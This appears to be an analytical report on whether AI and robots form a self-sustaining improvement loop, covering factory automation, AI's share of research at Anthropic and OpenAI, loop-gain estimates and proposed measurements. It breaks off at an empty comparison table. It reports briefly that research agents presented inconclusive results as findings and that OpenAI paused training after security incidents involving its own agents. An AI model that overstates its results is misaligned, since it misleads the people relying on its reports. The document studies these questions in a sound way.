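In a running chip plant, machines already do most of the direct work of making chips. Vehicles on overhead tracks carry silicon wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and software decides where each box goes next. People mostly maintain the equipment and investigate when too many chips fail. This automation is decades old and relies on purpose-built machines, so little of it comes from recent progress in AI or humanoid robots.

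Far more people work on the stages before a chip plant starts production. Construction crews have to build the plant, whose air and water must be much cleaner than a hospital's, and technicians install and adjust hundreds of machines. Suppliers also depend on skilled people to assemble those machines. Building another chip plant therefore takes a great deal of human work, even if few operators can run it.

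Building data centres and power stations is even less automated. Robots can mark out a floor plan, drill holes in ceilings or put solar panels in place, but people still drive most excavators, pull the cables and connect the transformers. The robots' share of the work is probably below 1%, but this is a guess, because construction statistics record workers and spending rather than the share of tasks done by machines. Sales of service robots are consistent with a low share. IFR counted almost 250,000 for 2025, and the three largest groups were for transport, hospitality and cleaning.

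Tesla owns an unusual number of the links in the loop. According to the company's update, quoted by ETV Bharat, it is building a chip plant in Austin and plans to start installing equipment there in 2027. It also expects to have 400 megawatts of computing for training its cars and humanoids by the end of 2026, and it makes large batteries that help power data centres. Yet a shortage of batteries still limits how fast it can increase vehicle production. If Tesla owned every link, the profits and data would go to one company, but each link would still need as much human work.

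### A rough estimate of closure

Together, the world's factories can already make more factories, but only with a lot of human work. We can therefore treat that work as the outside input and estimate the machines' share of production.

The broadest estimate starts from capital's share of income in American private business, which Jones and Tonetti put at 42%. If capital's share is similar across the whole chain from mine to finished robot, closure is at most about 42%. The true figure must be lower, because the 42% includes profits and land rent, and because people helped build the machines.

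A narrower estimate covers only industrial robots. If each of the 5.08 million robots does the work of two to four people, since many run for more than one shift, together they do the work of 10 to 20 million people. Very roughly 450 million people work in manufacturing, so the robots would be doing 2–4% of factory work. The share is certainly higher in a plant like FANUC's, but most of the parts and metals come from more ordinary factories.

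Humanoid robots do very little of the work. Judging by shipments, there are probably fewer than 100,000 of them. If one in ten does a full-time factory job, which is probably an overestimate, they do about 0.002% of the world's factory work.

| What we count | Share of the work | Output per unit of human work, compared with none of these machines | What is measured | What is a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
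| All machines, buildings and land | At most 42% | 1.7 | Capital's share of US business income | That making robots has a similar share |
| Industrial robots | 2–4% | 1.02–1.04 | Installations of robots | How many people each one replaces |
| Humanoids | About 0.002% | 1.00002 | Shipments, within a factor of about 1.5 | How many do productive work |

The third column uses the closure formula, and none of its values is close to 20, the value for a closure of 95%. If the number of industrial robots kept growing by 9% a year and each did as much as today's, it would be more than thirty years before they did half of today's factory work. Better control software could raise the share sooner by letting robot arms already in place do jobs they cannot do now.

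## How much does AI speed up research on AI and robots today?

AI already does a much larger share of the work in AI research than robots do in factories, but that share doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, whose engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported in November that outside reviewers had found the company developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, counting speedups from any cause. The three figures cover different periods, so they can't be compared exactly, but overall progress seems to have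 sped up less than code output.

The speed-up from AI is smaller for a whole project than for some of its tasks, because AI speeds up some tasks more than others and the slower ones hold back the project. The share of work that AI does, the speed-up of a single task and the speed-up of overall progress can therefore be very different numbers.

### What AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without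 any human involvement. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large pieces of work under close direction, and "leads" at level 4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Claude may judge itself leniently, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise in six months.

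Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a measure of who does the work. The index is much less informative about speed. If the 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also doubled the speed of the tasks on which it collaborates, the work would go about 2.4 times as fast. Both estimates are consistent with the published figures, and neither includes the time people spend supervising.

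OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent can spend eight hours on something a person would have finished in one, or would not have bothered to do.

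The agents also needed a lot of help. People stepped in at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than its measures of agent use.

These results may already be out of date, because the figures on success and intervention stop in July. The median researcher's spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, climbing steeply from late July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the steep climb began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, most of the published data describe weaker agents than the ones OpenAI's researchers now use.

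### How much faster do single tasks go?

Most estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers come from asking them. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as fast, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but programmers' estimates of their own speed have probably not become much more accurate. METR used this research when it criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, whose conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) also objected that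 the survey was poorly worded and its questions too coarse, and concluded that the answers were little evidence about the level of risk.

Agents do best when a computer can score the result, because they can try hundreds of variations and keep whatever raises the score. In one Anthropic experiment, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers.

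Many research questions have no score for an agent to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on two such questions, each the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but was not yet public. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra computing for experiments and web access. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

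The human reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Other AI systems wrote dozens of reviews that identified many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both stopped with over half of the $3,000 unspent.

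Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software tools and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original set-up is a less likely explanation for them. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but papers with scores this low would probably have failed a blind review too.

A sample of two cannot show how often agents fail, and newer models may do better. The experiment also left the agents alone for six days, whereas researchers at AI companies check on their agents and redirect them. It is therefore good evidence that agents could not yet run an open-ended project in mid-2026, but we can learn little from it about how much agents speed up a researcher who makes the decisions. AI may also be getting better at making those decisions. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices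 with what Claude would have done, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

### Where the gains go

In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, made one calculation used in training the company's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, because the calculation was a small part of the training. A 1% cut saves Google a lot of money, but a company would need many such discoveries to change the pace of AI development.

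The same thing happens in ordinary software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and make it work with everything else, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those tasks. The Next Web reports that people at Anthropic could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so review became the new limit. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, which is computer engineering's version of the weak-link problem.

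Chips may be another limit. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power, which may explain some of the increase. When OpenAI changed its security rules that month to restrict where researchers could run Astra, the computing power allocated to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Training of other models expanded to use about 85% of the freed computing power. One would expect this if researchers had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, although a single week is not much evidence.

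A large gain soon after researchers start using a new model could be a one-off, which is another reason for caution. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can reach only the lower branches. The robot picks very quickly at first, which would wrongly suggest that it could clear the orchard. Once the low apples are gone, people pick the rest at their old speed. But each new model may also be able to make improvements that the last could not, and if these abilities grow quickly enough, progress need not slow down.

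### Has progress itself become faster?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that development was going about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic let METR interview its researchers and see internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, so the estimate is far better informed than any made from public data. But outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the report, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

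Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the findings. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". By his account, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default.

More staff and more chips would not obviously explain a doubling. Leading AI companies have increased their staff two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. Over the same period, the efficiency of AI software improved at a fairly steady rate. If improvements keep getting harder to find, this growth may only maintain the pace. Something else probably changed at Anthropic, and help from AI is an obvious candidate, but the company may also have expanded unusually fast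 or found more good ideas than usual that year.

Anthropic and METR have also disagreed about how close Anthropic's models came to the company's warning levels. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and did not cross its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. METR examined Anthropic's case in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with access to a private version of the report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

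### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and his eight co-authors, all economists, tried to calculate the loop gain for AI software. They multiplied the strengths of three links: better AI increases research effort, more research effort makes AI software more efficient, and more efficient software makes AI better.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines AI's scores on many tests into one number. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points, judging from the effect of doubling the computing power used in training. Efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year, which suggests that a given percentage increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by the same percentage. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%, because that eventually makes the software about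 15% more efficient, which adds about one more point.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence about how much research effort each point adds, so they make a rough estimate from Anthropic's experience. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, nobody had clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If engineers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, which falls short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

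At 9% per point, the loop gain is about 0.56, which would more than double the effect of any improvement from outside the loop. But the result is sensitive to both of its main inputs, as the table shows. The first column gives three possible values for the productivity gain over the 16 points. The tenfold rate of improvement comes from a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that covers every stage of training.

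| Gain in researchers' productivity | Loop gain if software efficiency triples each year | Loop gain if it rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop would already sustain itself in the bottom right-hand corner. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and it applies only to people's tasks, which are just part of what research needs. The tenfold rate is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year while training runs kept growing four- to fivefold, Claude should have gained about 25 points a year, but it took well over a year to gain 16. A threefold yearly rise in efficiency fits better, though little is public about how much computing power recent models used.

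The strongest argument for a higher gain is that 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold increase had come in the last nine of the 16 points, each of those would have added more than 15%. Recent models probably add more per point than early ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Its researchers would be unlikely to have allowed that if the agents had been no more useful than before.

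A different method in the same paper gives some evidence against a loop. Studies from 2023 suggest that one more point on the index is worth about as much as having 16–35% more copies of the AI. The extra copies matter only in proportion to AI's share of the research budget, the rest of which goes to people and experiments. To reach 15% per point, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if the figure is 35%, and more than the whole budget if it is 16%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend. They also warn that the 2023 estimate is old and combines two studies of different tasks, so this evidence is not strong either.

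Even a gain above 1 might not last. If agents are good at improving only some parts of AI training, progress could surge until the other parts held it back. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency. AI can at most double that efficiency. They also think an acceleration could stay narrow, with AI improving quickly at tasks a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, but slowly at messier work. Such an acceleration would do little for robots, whose main difficulties are physical.

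Two of the nine authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Expert forecasts also vary. In a survey that METR published in August 2025, the median expert saw a 20% chance that growth in AI's effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) saw an 8% chance. Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, saw a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts could all be right, because AI might gain that ability without growth in its effective computing power tripling.

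Some researchers see the use of AI in research as a "mundane" extension of existing software tools, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop that the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025. That view was easier to believe before AI agents began doing most of the work in a quarter of Anthropic's research. But compilers and automatic testing also took over much of what programmers once did by hand, and how fast software improved still depended largely on the people who wrote it.

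### Does AI speed up the development of robots?

To train a robot in simulation, an engineer writes a reward, a formula that scores each attempt so that the control software can learn which movements work. Good rewards are hard to write. For example, a robot that earns points for moving forward may learn to fall as far forward as it can instead of walking. In 2023, researchers from Nvidia and several universities tested Eureka, a system in which the language model GPT-4 writes a reward and revises it based on how well the simulated robot performs after training. Eureka's rewards worked better than those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, and the average improvement was 52%.

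A 2024 follow-up, DrEureka, addressed the transfer from simulation to real robots. The language model also decided how much to vary friction, weight and other physical conditions during training, so that the robot could cope with small errors in the simulator. A real four-legged robot trained this way walked 34% faster than with rewards and settings chosen by people, and another learned to balance on a yoga ball. Both experiments compared how well the robots performed, so they don't show how much time engineers would save.

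In 2025, Anthropic's Project Fetch timed two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, as they programmed a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. It also wrote about nine times as much code, so here too the increase in code was several times the increase in speed.

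The trial had only one team on each side, so one talented person could account for much of the difference. Claude also helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, which an experienced roboticist would already know how to do. The trial is better evidence that AI lets more people work on robots than that it doubles the speed of a professional team. Professional teams also have work besides programming. For example, a coding agent could have done little to speed up Figure's work on moulds and suppliers.

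### What have robots given back to AI?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool used a mobile robot in an ordinary laboratory to look for catalysts that use light to make hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. Such robots can work day and night and don't mix up samples, so they can search a large set of recipes far faster than a student could.

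Recognising a discovery has proved harder. In 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, apparently without human intervention. Chemists who re-examined the data argued that the automatic analysis had misidentified many of the products and that none was a new material. The robots had mixed and heated the powders competently, but the software had misinterpreted the results, much as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did after competent engineering.

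Neither laboratory was working on computer chips, and a new material would take a long time to reach production chips. Chipmakers spent about a decade on hafnium-based insulators before Intel put them into mass production in 2007, because they had to make the material work with hundreds of other manufacturing steps. Robots that found a better insulator in a week would shorten the first part of that decade, but they would contribute to a loop only if they also shortened the work of getting the material into production.

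AI has contributed to chips more directly through design, which needs no robots. Google has used its AlphaChip system to lay out parts of several generations of the chips it trains its AI models on, so AI helped make the hardware for later AI. Google says AlphaChip produces layouts in hours that take engineers weeks or months. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that older methods often did as well or better, and Google replied that they had not trained AlphaChip properly beforehand. Whoever is right, layout is one stage in a process that takes years, so saving some weeks would bring the next chip forward only slightly.

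The data that robots collect has mostly helped the AI that controls robots. In 2023, researchers at 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. A model trained on the combined data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. This shows that robots can learn from other robots, even ones with different bodies. By contrast, the agents that write code at Anthropic and OpenAI learned from text and computer tasks, and a million recordings of robot arms picking up cups would probably do little to make them better at AI research.

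## Which measurements in the industries themselves would reveal a loop?

Humanoid shipments have recently doubled every five or six months. Ordinary causes could sustain that growth and falling prices for years, though many people will conclude from such figures that robots have begun to build themselves. To find a loop, we would have to examine what would change inside the factories and laboratories if they lost the newest robots or AI.

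### What else could make output soar?

If spending on robot factories grows faster each year, the doubling time of robot output can shrink even if no robot helps to make another. Suppose investors and governments raise that spending by 20% in one year, and by 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% in the years that follow. If output rises in proportion, it first doubles after 2.7 years and doubles again 1.7 years later. Something like this may already be happening in China, where government-founded robot schools account for much of the demand.

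Hiring more engineers has a similar effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI research as a loop in which better AI speeds up later research while improvements get harder to find. In the basic model, adding researchers or computing power speeds up progress without changing the loop gain. Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

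Humanoids also get cheaper because of other industries. They use batteries, motors and power electronics much like those in electric cars, whose makers buy them in far larger quantities. If such parts make up 40% of the cost of a $30,000 robot and get 15% cheaper in a year, the robot's cost falls by $1,800, or 6%, without any progress in robotics. One check is whether the same parts are also getting cheaper for electric bicycles, a product with no self-improvement loop.

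New products tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. In the standard version of this curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of eventual buyers who already own the product. When a tenth of them own it, the rate is only a tenth lower than at the start, so early growth looks almost exactly like growth from a compounding loop. The percentage growth rate never rises along a single curve of this kind. But if laboratories buy humanoids first, then entertainment companies, then factories, each new group can push the rate up again.

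A one-off gain from AI tools could also be mistaken for a loop. If better design software and real-time advice triple a factory's output per worker over five years, that output grows by about 25% a year and then levels off. The tenfold gain that Forethought expects from AI-directed human labour could keep growth high for longer.

Learning from production is harder to separate from other causes. According to Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*, the political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that when output grows exponentially, costs follow the same path whether they fall with experience or with time. Matt Clancy, who writes a newsletter on innovation research, describes a study that forecast the cost of solar panels under each assumption and got nearly identical results.

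Lower costs can also raise production, because a product sells more when it gets cheaper. If something other than experience lowered the cost, an analyst who compares cost with cumulative production may still credit experience with the whole fall. Nordhaus shows in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that estimates of learning will generally be too high when outside technical progress also lowers costs.

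Sudden changes in production can help separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because prices had fallen. They attributed roughly half the fall in costs to experience and half to time. If a new subsidy or an export ban suddenly doubled or halved robot production, we might learn more from the next few years of cost data than from a decade of smooth growth.

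### Could we see the acceleration?

Suppose one series doubles every 24 months. Another also takes 24 months to double at first, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months from the start | Accelerating series | Steady series | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 45.6 | 4 | 3.7 | 7% |
| 65.0 | 8 | 6.5 | 22% |
| 82.5 | 16 | 10.8 | 48% |
| 112.4 | 64 | 25.7 | 149% |

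After 82.5 months, or nearly seven years, the accelerating series has grown 16-fold and the steady one about 10.8-fold. We can see this 48% gap only because we know what the steady series would have done. Someone who had only the accelerating figures would fit a steady growth rate to them, and a doubling time of 20.6 months fits the whole period to within about 8%. That error is much smaller than the disagreement between research firms, whose counts of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by about 30%.

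Errors of that size would hide the pattern. If each count could be 20% too high or too low, the estimated date of each of the accelerating series' first four doublings could be wrong by about five to seven months in either direction, but the fourth doubling takes only six and a half months less than the first.

A change of definition could distort the comparison even more. If a statistical office began counting smaller robots and its total rose by 48% as a result, the steady series would end at the same value as the accelerating one. Published counts of the humanoids sold or made in 2025 already differ almost threefold, partly because the International Federation of Robotics leaves out short models. Annual figures would also provide only seven or eight data points over the period, so one late delivery or unusually large order could determine which curve fitted better.

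The difference becomes clear after eight doublings, or a little over eleven years, when even the best-fitting steady growth rate misses some of the figures by about a third. By then output has grown 256-fold, so the warning would come very late. An industry that starts with a doubling time of six months would go through its first four doublings in under two years, and its curve might be easier to recognise. But it would also be young, and subsidies and first-time buyers have the largest effects in young industries.

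Even a century of data may not show why growth is accelerating. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six measures of data storage, transmission and computing speed. Doubling times had shrunk in all six, and the researchers ruled out steady exponential growth statistically. They could not tell which alternative was right, because a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date fitted about as well as two periods of steady exponential growth with a break between them. The fitted curves nearly coincide over the years with data but diverge widely afterwards, so Nagy and colleagues call goodness of fit alone a "dangerous criterion". Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, when mechanical calculators could do little to design their successors, so doubling times can shrink for generations while people do most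 of the inventing.

Researchers disagree about whether these trends accelerated. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites the study that compiled Nagy and colleagues' data as evidence that technologies improve at constant yearly rates. It also warns that short stretches of noisy exponential growth can look like S-curves that disappear in longer series. A year or two of slower or faster robot sales would therefore be weak evidence against or for a loop.

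### How many human hours go into a robot?

A robot maker could count the hours its own staff spend on each robot, but the result would depend on how much of the robot it bought from others. Suppose a humanoid takes 100 hours at the company that assembles it and 400 hours across all its suppliers, including the mines. If the company then starts buying finished arms, its own hours might fall to 40 while the suppliers' hours rise to 450. It could truthfully announce a 60% reduction, although the total would have fallen by only 2%.

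The input-output tables that Binder used to calculate growth rates can also give the total. If *l* lists each industry's own hours per dollar of output, and *h* the hours along its whole supply chain, then

*h* = *l* + *h*(*A* + *D*)

where *A* covers the materials and parts that the industry uses up, and *D* the equipment that it wears out. The hours should include the people who operate robots remotely, correct their mistakes and write their software.

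Ordinary automation also lowers the human hours needed per robot, so a fall in that number is not enough to show a loop. If robot output rises eightfold while total human hours rise fourfold, hours per robot have halved, but the industry still needs more people. For robots to expand production without more people, hours per robot must halve each time output doubles.

It also matters why the hours fell. When Figure replaced machined parts with moulded ones, it saved a great deal of time without using humanoids. A useful record would separate the hours saved by redesign and conventional machinery from those saved by the newest robots.

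### Which parts are still missing?

Closure by value depends on prices, so it can rise just because bought-in parts get cheaper. Statisticians can avoid this by valuing each year's parts at the prices of a fixed year.

A takeover can cause the same confusion. A robot maker that buys its gear supplier raises its own closure, but the same people still cut the gears. We would therefore need to measure closure across the whole supply chain and count human work as an outside input.

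A list of the parts and services that the system cannot make for itself would be more useful than a percentage, because even a carefully calculated percentage can hide an essential part. For each item, the list would show who supplies it, how much more they could supply next year, and how long a new plant would take to build. If a loop were strengthening, the list would get shorter, and the supply of the remaining items would have to keep up with robot output. In ordinary growth, the same chips and machine tools may stay on the list for decades while their share of the cost shrinks.

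### Is research getting faster with the same resources?

AI companies can raise progress per human researcher by buying more chips for each one, so this measure is informative only if total research spending, including spending on AI, stays constant after adjusting for price changes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring research effort by dividing a company's research spending by an index of what it pays for staff and computing. If spending triples while these prices fall by a quarter, research effort has quadrupled. If software then improves only twice as fast as before, each unit of effort produces half as much progress.

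Outsiders cannot yet do this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend running AI for research. No existing price index suits the purpose either, because computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

If a company keeps the same people, chips and budget, its progress should slow unless the software loop sustains itself. But some algorithms help only at large scale. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, a better algorithm does nothing until the company has enough computing power to use it. A company that held its spending fixed could therefore see little improvement even if its AI had done excellent research.

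*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs and how much of its research budget goes to computing. If researchers shifted from writing code to checking AI's code, that would be good evidence of automation. Growth in their numbers would be weak evidence against automation, because researchers can become more valuable even when AI does everything except the tasks that only people can do.

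None of these measures shows whether automation compounds. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to developing their successors, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, partly, it argues, because more agents and computing power bring more repetition. A company could therefore hand almost all its research to AI without any self-sustaining acceleration.

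### Trials with and without the newest version

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the same research tasks to people alone, people with AI and AI alone. If AI alone did as well as people with AI, people would no longer be adding much to those tasks. The results would be hard to compare from year to year, though, because each trial would involve different people.

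An experiment to estimate a loop's gain should give the control group the previous AI model, because the gain depends on how much one more improvement adds. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, Anthropic's software loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made research 15% more productive.

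Such an effect is hard to detect. If two-thirds of similar projects take between 0.6 and 1.65 times as long as a typical one, a trial would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a 15% difference in duration. A company could run that many day-long tasks, but it would struggle to run that many six-month projects, where AI's poor judgement about research does the most harm.

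Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If the managers expected little gain from extra researchers alone, a company with a fixed stock of chips would probably also gain little from adding AI systems that do research. The answers would still be opinions, and they could be wrong, since programmers have misjudged even their own speed.

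Robot makers could run a simpler trial in which one assembly line uses the newest humanoids and a similar line uses conveyors and fixed arms. The company would compare the cost per finished robot on each line, including repairs and human help. If the costs were about the same, the humanoids would be adding very little to a loop, however many of them worked there.

### What happens when access stops?

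A company could test whether its progress depends on its newest AI model by withdrawing the model from randomly chosen teams for several months and leaving their staff, chips and projects unchanged.

The training pauses of 2026 were different because they stopped the training itself. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In September, it announced a wider pause that covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. A delay to the next model could result from the lost training alone, so it would reveal little about how much AI had been helping the researchers.

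Other things changed at the same time. OpenAI acted after security incidents involving its own agents, so some researchers presumably moved to security work. When it restricted where staff could run Astra, most of the freed computing power went to other training. Older models could still help with research. Two weeks is also much shorter than the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model, so much of any effect would appear later, mixed with the effects of new safeguards.

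Even a well-designed interruption can misstate how much AI contributes. At first, teams may still be using ideas and code that the AI has already produced, which makes its contribution look too small. Later, people who have not written code for a year may work more slowly than they did before they had AI, which makes its contribution look too large.

### Does each generation help to make the next?

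The most direct test of a loop is whether each generation lowers the cost or time of making its successor. Suppose a company uses second-generation robots to make one batch of its third-generation robot, and first-generation robots to make another. If the first batch costs 6% less, the saving comes from using the newer robots. Comparing the cost of the third generation with that of the second wouldn't isolate this effect, because the difference would also include cheaper batteries, a better design and any other changes between the two.

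A real but small contribution might shrink with each generation, reducing the cost of one by 6%, the next by 3% and the one after by 1%. A self-sustaining loop needs a contribution large enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements, so the company would have to repeat the test over several generations.

### From measured links to a loop gain

If trials measure the strength of every link, we can multiply them. Suppose a robot maker finds that robots that work 10% faster cut the cost of making their successors by 6%. A cost reduction of 10% leads customers to buy 5% more robots, and recordings from 10% more robots make the next model 9% faster. (The numbers are invented, and the last one is probably generous.) The loop gain is then

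0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27

The loop amplifies an initial improvement by a factor of 1.37, and then the effect fades. METR notes that some people call any such feedback recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. This loop would meet only the broader definition.

Errors in the links multiply as well. If all three links were 30% weaker than measured, the gain would be 0.09, and if all three were 30% stronger, it would be 0.59, still clearly below 1. If the estimated gain were 0.8, the same errors would give a range of 0.27 to 1.76.

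Each link must also start from the quantity that the previous link measured. If a trial measures lines of code and the next link starts from research effort, multiplying the two results is meaningless. If there are several routes round the loop, their gains add up. For example, if cheaper robots also brought in profits that paid for research, and this route had a gain of 0.2, the total gain would be 0.47 and the amplification about 1.9.

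Measuring one company at a time can miss some of these routes. Burtsev shows that an industry can become self-amplifying even if no company in it is, because companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a gain of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. The gain for the two together is 1.1.

Links in the loop can become stronger without better AI. Burtsev calculates the gain by taking the boost that better AI could give to research, multiplying it by the share that reaches the next model, and dividing by how much harder progress has become. If a new model could make research 20% more productive, half of that boost reaches its successor, and further progress becomes 15% harder, the gain is 10/15, or 0.67. If the company clears a backlog of unreviewed code so that 90% of the boost reaches the successor, the gain rises to 18/15, or 1.2.

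Links can also weaken as AI uses up the improvements it is good at. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that can improve only one of two necessary parts of model training. If each part uses half the computing power, making one of them 1% more efficient saves about 0.5% overall. Once that part is ten times as efficient, making it another 1% more efficient saves only about 0.09% overall. A gain measured this year may therefore overstate next year's.

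A loop could pass the threshold long before anyone noticed. In Burtsev's model, the length of a development cycle limits how fast an improvement's effect can grow, however much a company spends. With a gain of 1.1 and a cycle of one year, an extra 1% improvement would take at least 24 years to become an extra 10%. A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. In one of his illustrative scenarios, the gain never reaches 1, but AI takes 74 years to reach a level that would otherwise have taken 96.

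The table compares what we would expect to observe in each case.

| Observation | Ordinary growth predicts | A loop predicts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
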